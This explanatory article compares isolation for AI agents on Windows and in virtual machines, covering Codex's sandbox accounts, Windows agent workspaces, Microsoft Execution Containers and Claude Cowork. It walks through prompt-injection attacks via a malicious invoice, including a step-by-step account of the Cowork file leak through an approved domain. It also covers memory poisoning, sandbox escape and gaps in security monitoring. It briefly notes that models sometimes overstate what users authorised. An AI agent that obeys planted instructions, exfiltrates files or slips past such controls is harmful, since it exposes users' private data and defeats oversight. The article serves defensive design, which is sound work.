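OpenAI added the command runner after first trying to do without it. Windows wouldn't reliably let codex.exe, running as the user, start a process with another account's restricted token. The command runner avoids this problem because it already runs under the sandbox account. OpenAI keeps a copy of it in a folder where the sandbox accounts can run it but not modify it. Otherwise a malicious command could replace it with a version that skips step 5.

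The security of the passwords also depends on folder permissions. Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* describes their encryption as tied to the machine. With that form of encryption, the file can't be decrypted on another computer, but any account on the same PC that can read the file can use Windows to decrypt it.

Until March 2026, OpenAI's sandboxed commands ran under a separate account but on the same visible desktop as the user's programs. OpenAI saw a risk that the commands could interact with the user's windows or imitate them, so it moved each command to a private desktop by default. HP's developers had run into a similar weakness twenty years earlier, because Windows let any program send messages to any window on the same desktop.

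Company policy can make this setup fail by forbidding new local accounts or firewall changes, or by denying the new accounts the right to log on. Codex then falls back to OpenAI's first design, so an office that relies on the separate accounts should check which design each PC is using.

Codex can also use Microsoft Execution Containers, the isolation toolkit that Microsoft introduced in June 2026, but they haven't replaced the two accounts. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), which tracks the work of one of the sandbox's developers, shows that OpenAI added the option in September but left off by default the setting that makes Codex prefer the containers.

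### Why the accounts can read the user's files

OpenAI wanted Codex's commands to be able to read whatever the user could, because programming tools look for settings and libraries all over the disk. Commands in the first design could do this, since they ran as the user. But Windows doesn't let the new CodexSandboxOffline account open another user's profile folder, so even simple commands would have failed.

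OpenAI solved this by giving the sandbox accounts read access to the user's profile and to the Windows and program folders during setup. Commands in the sandbox can therefore read the user's documents but still can't change them. This gives up most of the secrecy that a second account normally provides.

The firewall makes up for some of this, because a command run under the offline account can read a contract but can't upload it. But Codex passes the output of commands to the model, which runs in the cloud, so the text may still reach OpenAI. Once the user allows network access, a single malicious command can read a file and send it to a stranger.

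The read access also caused faults. According to Gadget Hacks, users reported on GitHub in February 2026 that the sandbox accounts had permissions across all of C:\Users and, in some cases, entire secondary drives. Some could no longer use SSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote computers. One user blamed the permissions for problems in the Vivaldi browser and Cricut Design Space, a craft program, and reinstalling them didn't help. Entries for the sandbox accounts also remained after people uninstalled Codex. Polaris avoided this kind of problem by working on copies.

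OpenAI's *don't grant sandbox read access to ~/.ssh and a few other dirs*, a code change from the same month, confirms the SSH fault. It cites GitHub issue 12226 and explains that OpenSSH reports a problem if any other user can read a person's keys. In this case, another account could read them. The change excluded ten folders, including .ssh and the folders where tools for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services keep credentials.

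In April OpenAI also stopped granting access to the profile folder itself, as opposed to the items inside it. OpenAI's *windows-sandbox-rs* describes a scanner that also excludes any folder named in the user's SSH settings. In May, Gadget Hacks found no public confirmation that OpenAI had narrowed the access, but these changes show that it had. The evidence for the Vivaldi and Cricut problems is still a user's report.

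An exclusion list protects only the folders someone thought to include. The ten folders make sense for programmers, who keep keys in them, but the list omits Documents, where Maria keeps her passport scan, and AppData, where browsers store cookies. Chrome encrypts its cookies with keys tied to the user's account, but Firefox stores them unencrypted, so read access may be enough to copy a login.

Write access has also caused problems. A post by EricGT (2026) on OpenAI's forum quotes a GitHub issue from April in which a user found that the CodexSandboxOffline account had become the owner of a project directory. Writes kept failing until the user repaired the permissions as an administrator. This is one person's report, but such a fault is plausible when two accounts work on the same files.

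OpenAI responded to the February complaints by saying that broad read access was unlikely to change soon and that people who objected could use the first design. That design changes their file permissions less, but it's an odd remedy for a worry about secrecy, because commands run as the user and so can read the SSH keys too. Its network block is also weaker.

A better option is to narrow what Codex can read. OpenAI's *Permissions* gives an example profile that lets Codex read only the basic system files that tools need, write in chosen project folders and connect to approved websites. The profile can also deny access to particular files, such as the .env files where programmers often keep passwords. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) presents file and network limits like these as something the user controls on macOS, Linux and Windows. But the user has to know the setting exists and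 work out which folders a task needs.

### From commands to clicks

Like Claude Code's sandbox, the Codex sandbox covers commands but not clicks, so the programs that Codex clicks on still run as Maria. In *Codex Windows sandbox setup refresh fails; Computer Use and Node REPL unusable*, a user reports that a sandbox fault also disabled computer use, so some part of that feature seems to start through the sandbox.

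The agent's account limits its clicks in the same way only if the programs that receive them run under that account. Separate copies of the browser, the spreadsheet program and anything else the task needs must therefore be started under it. Those copies also need their own desktop, because an agent that can see the screen and move the mouse can click on Maria's windows if they appear alongside its own.

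Most of OpenAI's design still works with that arrangement. Access control lists apply to a spreadsheet program just as they do to a command, and a firewall rule for the agent's account covers every program that runs under it. The program that communicates with the model can run outside that account, as codex.exe does, so it can reach the cloud even when the agent's account has no network access.

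OpenAI granted the broad read access because programming tools need files from many places. Entering invoice totals requires only a spreadsheet and the invoices, so for office work Maria can start with an account that can't read any of her files and share a single folder with it.

### The invoice task under an agent account

Suppose Maria creates a standard account for the agent, along with a folder they can both use. She logs on to that account, opens a browser and a spreadsheet program, and starts the task.

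The agent gets stuck almost at once. Both supplier websites require a login, because Maria's cookies are in her profile. The agent can't access her mailbox either. Maria goes back to her own account, downloads the invoices and saves them in the shared folder.

The spreadsheet is in the user's Documents folder, which the agent can't open. She could add the agent to that one file's access control list, but many spreadsheet programs save by writing a temporary file next to the original, so the agent would need write access to the whole folder. Putting a copy of the spreadsheet in the shared folder is safer, and she still has the original if something goes wrong.

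Now the agent can enter the totals. Suppose the model obeys the hidden line when it opens the malicious invoice. It looks for other files to send, but Windows blocks access to Maria's profile, so her contracts and passport scan are safe. The only files of hers it can take are those she put in the shared folder or left somewhere open to every account, such as C:\Invoices.

The agent has no mail account for sending the spreadsheet and the invoices, but it could use its browser to upload them to a stranger's website. Maria can prevent this with a firewall rule like the one for CodexSandboxOffline, provided the program that connects to the model runs outside the agent's account. The rule won't interfere with the agent's work, because its only remaining job is data entry, which doesn't need the internet.

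The agent can still damage the spreadsheet, because it has permission to edit it. The hidden line might contain an instruction to change a total or replace a supplier's bank details. Maria now emails the file to her accountant from her own account, and she has to check the figures first.

She also had to do three of the four steps at least partly by hand, and she couldn't use her own desktop while the agent was working. An ordinary Windows PC shows one person's desktop at a time, and a program that controls the screen generally needs its desktop to be active.

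## How do Windows agent workspaces work?

The agent workspace gives an agent its own standard account and a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so the agent can fill in a spreadsheet in the background while Maria writes a letter on the same PC. Microsoft announced it in October 2025 for Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls in ordinary Windows programs.

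Microsoft began releasing the workspace and Copilot Actions to Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows, in November 2025. Other companies' agents can run under similar limits through Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), the isolation toolkit that Codex supports.

### Turning it on

The workspace stays off until an administrator turns on a setting named "Experimental agentic features". According to Microsoft, the setting then applies to every user of the device. Turning it on does not start an agent in anyone's account, because the setting contains no AI of its own, but it lets every user run an agent such as Copilot Actions without asking the administrator.

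Once the setting is on, Windows can create accounts for agents, much as OpenAI's setup program does for Codex. Each agent has its own account, workspace and permissions, so sharing files with one agent doesn't share them with another. Microsoft also requires any agent that integrates with Windows to be signed by a trusted source, which allows Microsoft to block a malicious agent later.

Maria can watch the agent's desktop and take over at any point. Copilot Actions may also ask her to approve a sensitive step.

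Early versions had some odd side effects. A PC wouldn't go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation. When people tried to shut down, Windows could warn them that someone else was still using the PC, because the agent was logged on under another account.

### What the agent can open

By default, the agent can use any program available to all users of the PC. Office suites usually are, but some programs install only for the person who downloaded them, and the agent can't use those. To limit access further, an administrator can install programs only for particular people or only for agents.

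The agent doesn't get Maria's logins either. If it opens her mail program, it should see the same setup screen as a new employee.

Windows treats six folders in Maria's profile as a single unit: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview, an agent that needed files from her profile got read and write access to all six, and Maria could prevent this only by turning off the whole feature.

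Microsoft improved this in December 2025, starting with preview build 26100.7344. Windows now asks for consent by default when an agent requests the folders, and each agent has a settings page with three choices:

- **Allow always:** the agent can use the six folders whenever it needs them.
- **Ask every time:** Windows prompts the user when the agent needs them.
- **Never allow:** Windows refuses the request.

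Maria can now give two agents different access, but she still can't give an agent access to one folder without the others. An agent that needs one spreadsheet in Documents also gets access to her passport scan, downloads and family photos.

| Location | What the agent can do there |
|---|---|
| The six personal folders | Read and write, if Maria consents |
| The rest of Maria's profile | Nothing, unless she authorises it |
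| Folders open to all authenticated users | Whatever those folders allow any user to do |
| The agent's own profile | Read and write |

"Authenticated users" is a built-in Windows group of every account that has logged on, including agents' accounts. The agent can therefore open the PC's public folders without a prompt, and probably C:\Invoices too. "Never allow" covers only the six folders, so to keep the agent out of the others, Maria would have to move her files or change those folders' permissions.

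The six folders don't include AppData, so even an agent with full consent doesn't get the cookies for Maria's signed-in websites. But the agent can overwrite or delete the files it reads, while the Codex accounts mostly have read access only. A mistake like the one in which Codex deleted people's home folders could still empty all six.

### Connectors and shared consent

Clicking through a program is slow, so Windows also offers connectors, which are programs that give an agent specific functions, such as searching files or adding a calendar entry. Connectors use a standard called Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers call them MCP servers, although the ones described here run on the user's own PC.

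Windows keeps a registry of connectors on the device. An agent's requests to them go through a proxy, a program in the middle that handles consent, auditing and containment, according to Microsoft. By default, Windows runs the connectors in a separate session under an agent account. Microsoft sets out what a contained connector can and can't reach:

| A contained connector can | A contained connector can't |
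|---|---|
| Use the internet | Open Maria's files without her permission |
| Read and write the agent's own files and settings | Reach Maria's settings or credentials |
| Run programs in the agent's session | Reach the programs and windows Maria is using |
| Open certain files of Maria's, with her consent | Run programs that change Maria's session |

Internet access makes the consent prompt much more important, because a connector that can read a file can also send it to a stranger. Microsoft describes no limit on which websites a connector may contact.

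Maria also gives her consent to the host app, the program she deals with directly, and not to a single connector. Suppose her host app uses one connector that reads invoices and another that converts currencies:

1. The invoice connector requests access to her Documents folder.
2. Windows asks Maria, and she agrees, because an invoice reader obviously needs invoices.
3. Windows grants the access to the host app.
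4. The currency converter can now read her Documents folder as well.

If the currency converter is malicious, it can upload Maria's contracts without first requesting access to her documents, which she would probably have refused.

Microsoft probably chose this design because the connectors share an account, so an access control list can't give them different permissions. Microsoft could fix this by giving each connector its own account or adding a separate check in the proxy. For now, Maria should check the host app's full list of connectors before she agrees to anything.

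A connector can run in containment only if it is an ordinary Windows executable in a package that gives Windows a verifiable identity for it. Connectors distributed as "MCP bundles" don't qualify. A setting named "Reduce protections for agent connectors" lets people run connectors with more access for testing. Microsoft warns that this setting may expose the device to additional threats, so it should stay off on Maria's office PC.

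### Microsoft Execution Containers

Before the agent starts, a developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations the agent may use. The policy can also cover the screen and clipboard. MXC translates the policy into restrictions that the operating system enforces.

*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's announcement of the general release, gives the example of a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to change the website's files and read the server's configuration, but it should not change that configuration. It might still try to if that seems the quickest way to finish. With the right policy, the container blocks the change, and the agent can't edit the policy to give itself permission.

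This protection depends on someone writing a good policy and enforcing it. MXC has three modes, according to *Microsoft посадила ИИ на короткий поводок. Windows получила цифровые клетки* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. "Enforcement" blocks forbidden actions, and "Learning" blocks them and records the attempts. "Permissive" records forbidden actions but allows them. Developers can use it to find out what an agent needs before they restrict it, but the policy doesn't protect anything until they switch to another mode.

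MXC offers several kinds of container. The main choice for an agent on Maria's PC is between a process container and a session container:

| | Process container | Session container |
|---|---|---|
| What it encloses | One process and the code it runs | A whole Windows session |
| Where it runs | In the user's own session | In a separate session with its own account |
| Desktop and clipboard | The user's, with access set by policy | Its own |
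| Available on | Windows 11, macOS and Linux | Windows 11 |
| Best suited to | Coding agents that run many short commands | Long tasks that need a desktop |

On Windows, the process container builds on operating-system features such as AppContainer, which OpenAI rejected when it designed its own sandbox. The process container is fast because Windows doesn't have to start another desktop or a virtual machine.

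A process container around the agent's program has the same gap as Codex's sandbox, because the programs the agent clicks on run outside the container. The container's policy could block screen access, but the agent needs that access to do its job. A session container can also enclose the programs the agent clicks on.

### What a separate desktop stops

Programs that share a desktop can interfere with one another in ways that file permissions don't prevent. Microsoft lists three problems that a separate session mitigates.

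The first is interface spoofing, where a program imitates something the user trusts. A malicious program the agent downloaded might draw a window that looks like Maria's password prompt. If the agent runs in a separate session, the fake prompt appears on the agent's desktop, where Maria isn't typing.

The program could also try input injection, which means sending clicks or keystrokes to one of Maria's windows, for example to press "Send" in her mail program. Windows doesn't deliver ordinary simulated input from one session to another, so this works only on windows in the agent's session.

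The last problem is data leaking between sessions, for example through the clipboard. If Maria copies a password from her password manager while an agent is working on her own desktop, the agent may be able to paste it. A separate session has its own clipboard, so the password stays in Maria's clipboard.

None of this stops prompt injection. A fake window in the agent's own session can also fool the agent, perhaps more easily than it would fool Maria.

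### From the June preview to the October release

The first public version of MXC was of little use for computer-use agents. Microsoft said in June 2026 that it would support only non-interactive sessions, with more to follow. Such a session can run commands, but an agent that works from screenshots needs a desktop it can see and click on. The agent workspace already provided such a desktop for Copilot Actions, so the limit seems to have been in what Microsoft was ready to offer other developers rather than in Windows itself.

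Session containers were also experimental, according to Origin's study of MXC's internals, and they required an Insider build of Windows. Microsoft warned in the project's code repository that people shouldn't treat any MXC profile as a security boundary yet. It knew of cases where the toolkit generated policies that allowed too much. On Windows, the toolkit also couldn't yet block a particular folder by name or filter connections by destination.

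MXC became generally available on 7 October. The release includes process containers on Windows 11, macOS and Linux. It also includes session containers and containers for Linux programs, but only on Windows 11. Microsoft's micro-VM is still experimental. On Windows, official support for process containers starts with Windows 11 version 24H2, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026).

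It is less clear whether session containers now support interactive work. Antipov says a session container has its own desktop and recommends it for long tasks in which an agent has to use application windows. This suggests Microsoft has lifted the June restriction, but he doesn't report testing whether an agent can click through a program in one. Developers should test this on their own version of Windows before building a product around it.

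General availability also doesn't show how strong the boundary is. CodeReport Global cautions against treating the release as a security certification, and notes that different containers enforce different limits. Microsoft made a firmer commitment for the agent workspace in 2025, when it promised to defend the underlying boundaries under its security servicing criteria, the rules it uses to decide which flaws deserve a security update. Under that promise, Microsoft should treat a way out of the workspace as a vulnerability and fix it.

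The workspace hasn't had a comparable launch. Microsoft's support article, last revised in December 2025, describes it as an experimental preview. The October release covers MXC, whose session containers give an agent much the same account, session and desktop as the workspace does. Session containers may replace the workspace for most developers, but this is a guess.

The future of Copilot Actions is also uncertain. In *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, Millward (2026) reports that Microsoft is rebuilding Copilot and plans to let it organise files and carry out workflows on the PC with the user's permission. Millward doesn't say whether it will do this in an agent workspace.

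### Whose name is in the log

If something goes wrong, a separate account also makes it easier to work out what happened. Windows can log each attempt to open a file, along with the account and program involved, in its security log. An administrator has to turn on this auditing beforehand and choose which files it covers.

Suppose Maria and her agent are both working one morning. The log might contain these invented entries:

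| Time | Account | Program | File |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:41 | Maria | Word processor | Letter to landlord |
| 10:42 | Maria's agent | Browser | Passport scan |
| 10:43 | Maria | Word processor | Letter to landlord |

If the agent had run as Maria, all three rows would have shown her name. An investigator would have had to guess from the program and the time whether she had opened the scan herself. Microsoft's tags for coding agents address the same problem without a second account, but they work only if the agent's software or Windows applies them correctly.

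Microsoft describes two types of identity for agents in session containers. A local identity exists only on one PC, which is enough to tell entries in that PC's log apart. The other type is an identity in Entra, the service companies use to manage accounts across their PCs and cloud services. A company could use it to follow one agent across many machines, and it may also help the agent sign in to services. In October 2026 Microsoft said Windows would "soon" enable Entra to help distinguish agents' activity from people's, so companies couldn't yet rely on it for this.

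The 10:42 entry proves that a program running under the agent's account opened the passport scan. The log would contain the same row whether Maria asked for the scan, the model picked the wrong file, or the malicious invoice contained an instruction to upload it, so we can't tell from the entry why the program opened the scan.

The agent's account name in the log doesn't prove that the agent performed an action. The user can take over the workspace and control the mouse, and because programs there run under the agent's account, the user's clicks would presumably be logged as the agent's. This matters in an office, where an employee might be tempted to blame the agent for their own actions.

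To establish intent, an investigator also needs to know what Maria asked for and what the agent had just read. One of Microsoft's design principles is that agents should log their activities and Windows should be able to verify those activities in a tamper-evident audit log. These records would help a great deal, but an agent's own explanation would still need checking against the original request, since Anthropic has found that its models sometimes overstate what the user authorised.

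### Objections and Microsoft's answers

The workspace relies heavily on the judgement of the person who turns it on. Microsoft warns that hidden instructions could lead an agent to steal data or install malware, and recommends that users understand the security implications first, which is a lot to expect of someone who wants help with invoices. The feature is off by default, and Microsoft says it will add finer controls before a general release. It has already added consent settings for each agent, although these still group six folders together.

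Developers on the forum Hacker News have also questioned how MXC's controls on a local process would translate into permissions for external services, according to CodeReport Global. The controls don't set those permissions. A container can block an agent from connecting to Maria's mail provider, but if the policy allows the connection and the agent has her login, the provider decides what the agent may read or delete. Microsoft's planned Entra integration should help companies restrict agents separately from their users, at least on services that use Entra.

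A label such as "works with MXC" may also mislead buyers. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and several other agents supported MXC at its general release, and Microsoft expected Claude Code to follow. Antipov notes that a product can support MXC without using every level of isolation. A coding agent might run its commands in a process container but leave its clicks unrestricted, as Codex's own sandbox does. Microsoft's response is to give companies central control through Intune, its service for managing office PCs, but in October Intune policies for MXC process containers were still due "soon", according to Millward.

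It is unclear whether any of these boundaries will hold against more capable models. Microsoft says that language models are developing the ability to escape sandboxes, and gives this as a reason to build the micro-VM. Process and session containers both share the Windows kernel with Maria's own programs. These containers are probably good enough for an office chore, where the main danger is an agent with too many permissions, but an agent that runs unknown code from the internet needs something stronger.

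Microsoft also says that Defender, its antivirus software, provides real-time protection against prompt injection. The announcement gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how much this protection would reduce Maria's risk.

### The invoice task in a workspace

Suppose Maria has a preview version of Windows with the December 2025 consent settings. She turns on the workspace and asks Copilot Actions to do her monthly invoices.

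The agent has to log in to the supplier websites because the browser in the workspace has none of Maria's cookies. Maria could take over the desktop and type her passwords, but the agent would then be signed in as her. Instead, she uses her own browser to download the invoices, including the ones in her mailbox, to her Downloads folder.

The agent then requests access to her files, and Maria agrees. This step is more convenient than with the agent account she set up by hand, because the agent can open the invoices in Downloads and the original spreadsheet in Documents. She doesn't have to make a shared folder or copy the spreadsheet. She also gets her own desktop back, so she answers her email while the agent enters the totals.

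Then the agent opens the malicious invoice. If the model follows the hidden line, it can open Maria's passport scan and contracts, which are in Documents, and upload them to a stranger's website through the browser. Windows allows the file access because Maria consented to it. The agent may ask her to approve the upload if it recognises the step as sensitive. It can't email the files from Maria's account because it has no access to that account.

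In this case, the ready-made workspace protects her files less well than the account she set up herself, because of the folder consent and the open internet connection. She can address the first by choosing "Never allow" for the six folders and putting the invoices and a copy of the spreadsheet in a public folder, which the agent can open without her consent. An attacker could then steal or alter only those files and anything else that every account can reach. Tom could also read the files in the public folder, so she should empty it afterwards.

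A developer could use MXC to close the other gap by writing a policy that lets the agent contact only its own AI service. Maria can't easily do this herself for Copilot Actions, because the preview's settings control access to files and connectors but not to websites.

In either version, she still has to check the spreadsheet and email it to her accountant herself, as she did with the agent account.

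## What does a virtual machine add, and what still gets through?

A VM starts without any of Maria's files, programs or signed-in websites. An agent with its own account on her PC can still open folders that every user shares, such as C:\Invoices, and connect to other programs on the machine. An agent that works entirely inside a VM can use only what someone copies in, shares with it or leaves open on the network. When files leaked from Claude Cowork, they left through one of those openings, and the VM's isolation did not fail.

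### What AI companies tell developers

Anthropic recommends four precautions to developers who build computer-use agents with its models:

1. Run the agent in a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges.
2. Keep sensitive data away from it, including login details.
3. Limit its internet access to a list of approved domains.
4. Ask a person to confirm actions with real consequences, such as payments.

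Asking for confirmation is easy to get wrong because Claude can reply with several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. If the program asks only once per reply, a single approval may cover a whole purchase, so the program has to check before each action.

OpenAI similarly recommends a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, limited network access, and keeping credentials out of the pages and screenshots that the model sees. Google tells developers to use a sandboxed VM or container and supplies one based on Docker, a tool for running containers. Because its computer-use feature is still a preview, Google also advises against using it for tasks that involve sensitive data or where mistakes can't be corrected.

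The example desktop in OpenAI's container instructions can't reach outside websites, other containers or the host's network. OpenAI warns developers not to share personal files, credentials or the Docker socket with it. Programs use the socket to control Docker, so one with access to it can usually start a new container that includes any of the host's folders. For tasks that need the internet, OpenAI recommends a VM or an environment that can reach only the necessary sites.

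This advice is much stricter than what the companies do in their own desktop apps, which let the agent click on the user's real programs. The difference makes some sense, because a developer can prepare a machine for one job, while someone who buys a desktop assistant wants it to use the programs they already have. But the risks described in the developer documentation are the same in both cases.

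### A VM and a container are different boundaries

A VM is a stronger boundary than an ordinary container because it has its own kernel, while a container shares the host's. Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users, *Choose a sandbox environment*, describes a dedicated VM as the strongest separation, but rates the effort of setting one up as "high", compared with "medium" for a ready-made development container.

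Some containers fall in between. When Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, Anthropic uses gVisor, a program that handles most of the requests the container would otherwise send to the host's kernel, so much less of that kernel is open to attack.

The difference between a container and a VM also depends on the computer's operating system. Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Windows PC or a Mac, Docker runs them inside a small Linux VM. An agent that broke out of its container would land in that VM instead of in Windows or macOS. But Docker's VM often has access to the user's files, so it's a weaker boundary than a VM that shares nothing with the host.

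For Maria's invoices, the choice between a container and a VM matters less than what she shares with it. A container with no shared folders protects her passport scan better than a VM that can access her whole Documents folder.

### Disposable machines and snapshots

An image is a saved copy of a disk with an operating system and programs already installed. A disposable VM starts from a clean image, and its owner deletes the VM after the task. A snapshot records a VM's state at one moment so that the owner can restore that state later.

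Suppose a malicious invoice gets the agent to install a program that records everything typed on the machine. The program could still be there next month if the agent runs under a separate account. Deleting a disposable VM after the task removes the program, along with any cookies or passwords in the VM.

Deleting the virtual machine can't recall an email, retrieve an uploaded file, or undo changes to a folder on the host. Restoring an old snapshot brings back security flaws that the owner has since patched. A snapshot taken after someone signs in to a website may preserve that login.

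A shared folder can carry an attack from one VM to the next, even if each starts clean. Suppose the agent keeps a file called "Notes for next month" in the folder and follows a hidden instruction to add a stranger's address to it. Maria deletes the VM, but the agent in the next one reads the same notes. Anthropic calls this persistent memory poisoning and expects it to become more of a problem as agents keep more information between sessions.

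The attack can also move out of the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed Claude Code session can write to Claude Code's own configuration files, it can leave commands there that run without a sandbox at the next launch. Similarly, an infected spreadsheet can carry an attack out of the VM if Maria copies it to her own desktop and opens it there. She should treat everything that comes out of the VM as untrusted.

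### Cowork's original design

In the first version of Cowork, which ran the whole agent in the VM, the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain. Anthropic gave the VM only a session token with reduced permissions. Cancelling the token doesn't affect the user's own login.

Cowork can share a folder as read-only, read and write, or read and write without deletion. Maria could make her folder of invoices read-only and let the agent change only the folder with the spreadsheet. Even with the third option, the agent may be able to replace the spreadsheet's contents.

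Shared folders can also contain links to files elsewhere. If Cowork checked only the link's location, Claude could follow it to a file outside the folder. Cowork therefore has to find the file the link points to and check that file's location.

Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for the VM. Two work outside the guest's kernel, so they would still hold if Claude gained full control of the guest.

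Cowork's first version also had no way to make exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, and a hidden instruction or a tired user can get that program to let a command out. Cowork's first version had no such program, so commands couldn't get out this way.

### Why Anthropic moved parts of Cowork out of the VM

The agent's control loop now runs on the host, so Claude can still use its file and web tools and help troubleshoot when the VM won't start. Attempts to run code then return the message "workspace unavailable".

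Anthropic also moved local connectors, the ones that run on the user's own computer, out of the VM. They were harder to audit inside it, and updates to the VM could break them. Some couldn't work there at all because they needed a database or another program on the host.

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that Claude's file tools and web requests in local sessions now run on the host, where the app's own permission system limits them. Ordinary application code therefore enforces the limit on files that the hypervisor used to enforce. Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact because the VM still restricts the code Claude runs. But it also warns that the software a company builds for itself is often the weakest part, so relying on the app to limit file access seems to be a real loss of protection, though probably a small one.

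The change matters more for local connectors. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that these connectors have the same permissions as any other program the user runs. If Maria installs a malicious connector for her accounting software, it can read her whole user profile, regardless of which folder she has shared with Claude. Companies can disable local connectors on the computers they manage.

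Desktop computer use still bypasses the VM, and Anthropic notes that it isn't limited to the folders the user has connected. Cowork normally asks before permanently deleting a file, but computer use skips this check, so Claude could delete the file by clicking in a program that Maria has approved.

### What now runs in Anthropic's cloud

Anthropic started running Cowork sessions on its own servers in July 2026, according to its release notes. On 6 October it required this for new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says users can't switch back, though they can finish tasks they had already started on their computers. People who want new tasks to run locally have to use Claude Code. Companies that already had Cowork on their desktops can still run local sessions.

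Each cloud session gets its own sandbox, which the service destroys when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach the user's home or office network. All its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows only approved destinations. Tokens inside the sandbox expire within hours. Anthropic keeps the credentials for connectors such as Gmail out of the sandbox and calls those connectors from its own servers.

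This is a stronger boundary around the code, and Maria can close her laptop while Claude works. But Claude can still work on her computer through the desktop app:

| What Claude does in a cloud session | Where it happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | A temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | The sandbox and its proxy |
| Opens or changes a file on Maria's PC | Her PC, through the desktop app | The folders she has connected |
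| Reads her mail through a connector | Anthropic's servers and her mail provider | The access she has given the connector |
| Uses a website | A browser on her PC | Browser permissions and safeguards |
| Clicks in a desktop program | Her own desktop | The programs she has approved |

Computer use therefore has the same weakness as before, even though the rest of the session runs in a data centre. The last two rows and local file access require the desktop app to be open, so closing it cuts off Claude's access to the PC. Anthropic is gradually extending computer use to Team and Enterprise customers, so more offices will have to decide whether to allow it.

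When Claude needs a file from a connected folder, it fetches a copy of only that file. Anthropic's servers process the copy, and deleting the session deletes it, subject to the company's retention rules. Cloud sessions protect Maria's PC better than local ones but send more of her files to Anthropic. The difference in what they send is smaller than it sounds, because local sessions also use Claude models that run in the cloud.

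Disposable sandboxes can also discard useful work. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says Cowork saves the files Claude delivers but not its working files. If one of those working files is a list of unmatched invoices, Maria has to ask for it before the session ends to keep it.

### The Cowork file leak

Someone outside Anthropic found a way to steal files from Cowork while it was running in its local VM. Cowork used egress control to limit the VM's internet access to approved domains. One of these was api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs in order to work at all. Anthropic describes the attack as follows:

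1. The user's shared folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an API key, a credential for the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. Claude read the file and followed the instructions.
3. It opened other files in the shared folder.
4. It sent them to Anthropic's Files API, a service for storing files, with the attacker's key.
5. The VM's proxy saw that the destination was api.anthropic.com and let the request through.
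6. Anthropic's service stored the files in the attacker's account.

Claude was allowed to read the files and contact the domain, so the attacker didn't have to escape from the VM or break its file permissions. The user only had to put a bad file in the folder, which is easy to do when the folder is full of invoices from other people.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic's API. The proxy allows only requests that carry the VM's own token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from somewhere else.

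The new proxy has to decrypt the traffic first, because websites normally encrypt everything except the domain name. An ordinary filter can therefore detect that a program is contacting Anthropic, but not whose account it is using.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the VM because its servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software. The attacker's key was valid, and it was suspicious only because it came from Maria's VM but belonged to somebody else. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel may be able to tamper with a proxy there. In cloud sessions, Anthropic filters traffic outside the sandbox, which avoids that weakness for the destination filter.

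### Allowing a domain allows everything it can do

Anthropic had thought of its list as a filter on destinations. After the leak, it concluded that approving a domain grants the agent every function it can reach there. The same thing happens with ordinary websites:

| Site Maria allows | What she wants | What else the agent may be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Her webmail | Read the invoices | Send mail to anyone |
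| A file-sharing service | Download a supplier's documents | Upload hers to a stranger's account |
| A supplier's website | Download an invoice | Place an order or change her details |

Only some of these actions need a login, and an attacker could supply it. A stranger could put a password for the file-sharing service in the malicious invoice, just as the attacker in the Cowork case supplied a key. Keeping Maria's own credentials out of the VM wouldn't stop that upload.

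A better rule covers functions as well as domains. It could allow downloads from the file-sharing service but block uploads, or accept requests only from one account. Such rules take more work and can break when a website changes. For a task that needs no internet, cutting off the guest's network is easier and safer.

An egress rule also works only on traffic that passes through it. Anthropic warns that Cowork's network settings don't cover web search, connectors or Claude in Chrome. They also don't cover Cowork's web-fetch tool, which downloads pages through Anthropic's servers. That tool can open only search results and addresses the user has shared, which presumably makes it harder for a hidden instruction to send out data in a made-up web address.

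If an office approves only one domain, its agent may still read strangers' web pages and send email through other tools, which the administrator has to turn off separately.

### What security software can't see

Many companies' PCs run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors programs, files and network connections for signs of an attack. When companies tried Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't show them what Claude was doing. Anthropic explained that the VM that confines Claude also keeps the security software out. From the host, the whole guest looks like a single hypervisor process.

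If Claude opened 300 files in a shared folder and packed them into an archive inside the guest, the EDR software on the host might detect some of the file access but not the commands behind it. The software can't monitor cloud sessions because they don't run on the company's PCs.

Anthropic first offered event logs that administrators could collect afterwards, and admitted that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. Anthropic says Team and Enterprise customers can now stream Cowork's events to their own monitoring tools. This is a good improvement, but customers still depend on Cowork to report events correctly, while EDR software would monitor the machine independently.

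Anthropic points out that if a hidden instruction gets Claude to send a file through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore tries to inspect what tools return before Claude reads it, even though this slows Claude down and misses some attacks.

A company can get some of this visibility back by running its own security software inside the guest. That is easier with a VM it manages itself than with a sealed product like Cowork.

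### Windows 365 for Agents

Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents became generally available in the company's June 2026 release. It provides a pool of Cloud PCs, which are Windows VMs in Microsoft's data centre. An agent checks out a machine from the pool, and the service resets it after use.

The agent signs in to the Cloud PC as an "agent user", a type of Entra account. This account has no password, according to Marcussen, so a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal one. The company's administrators manage the pool through Intune and can install their own software on the machines before any agent uses them. They should be able to include security software, which they can't do with Cowork's VM.

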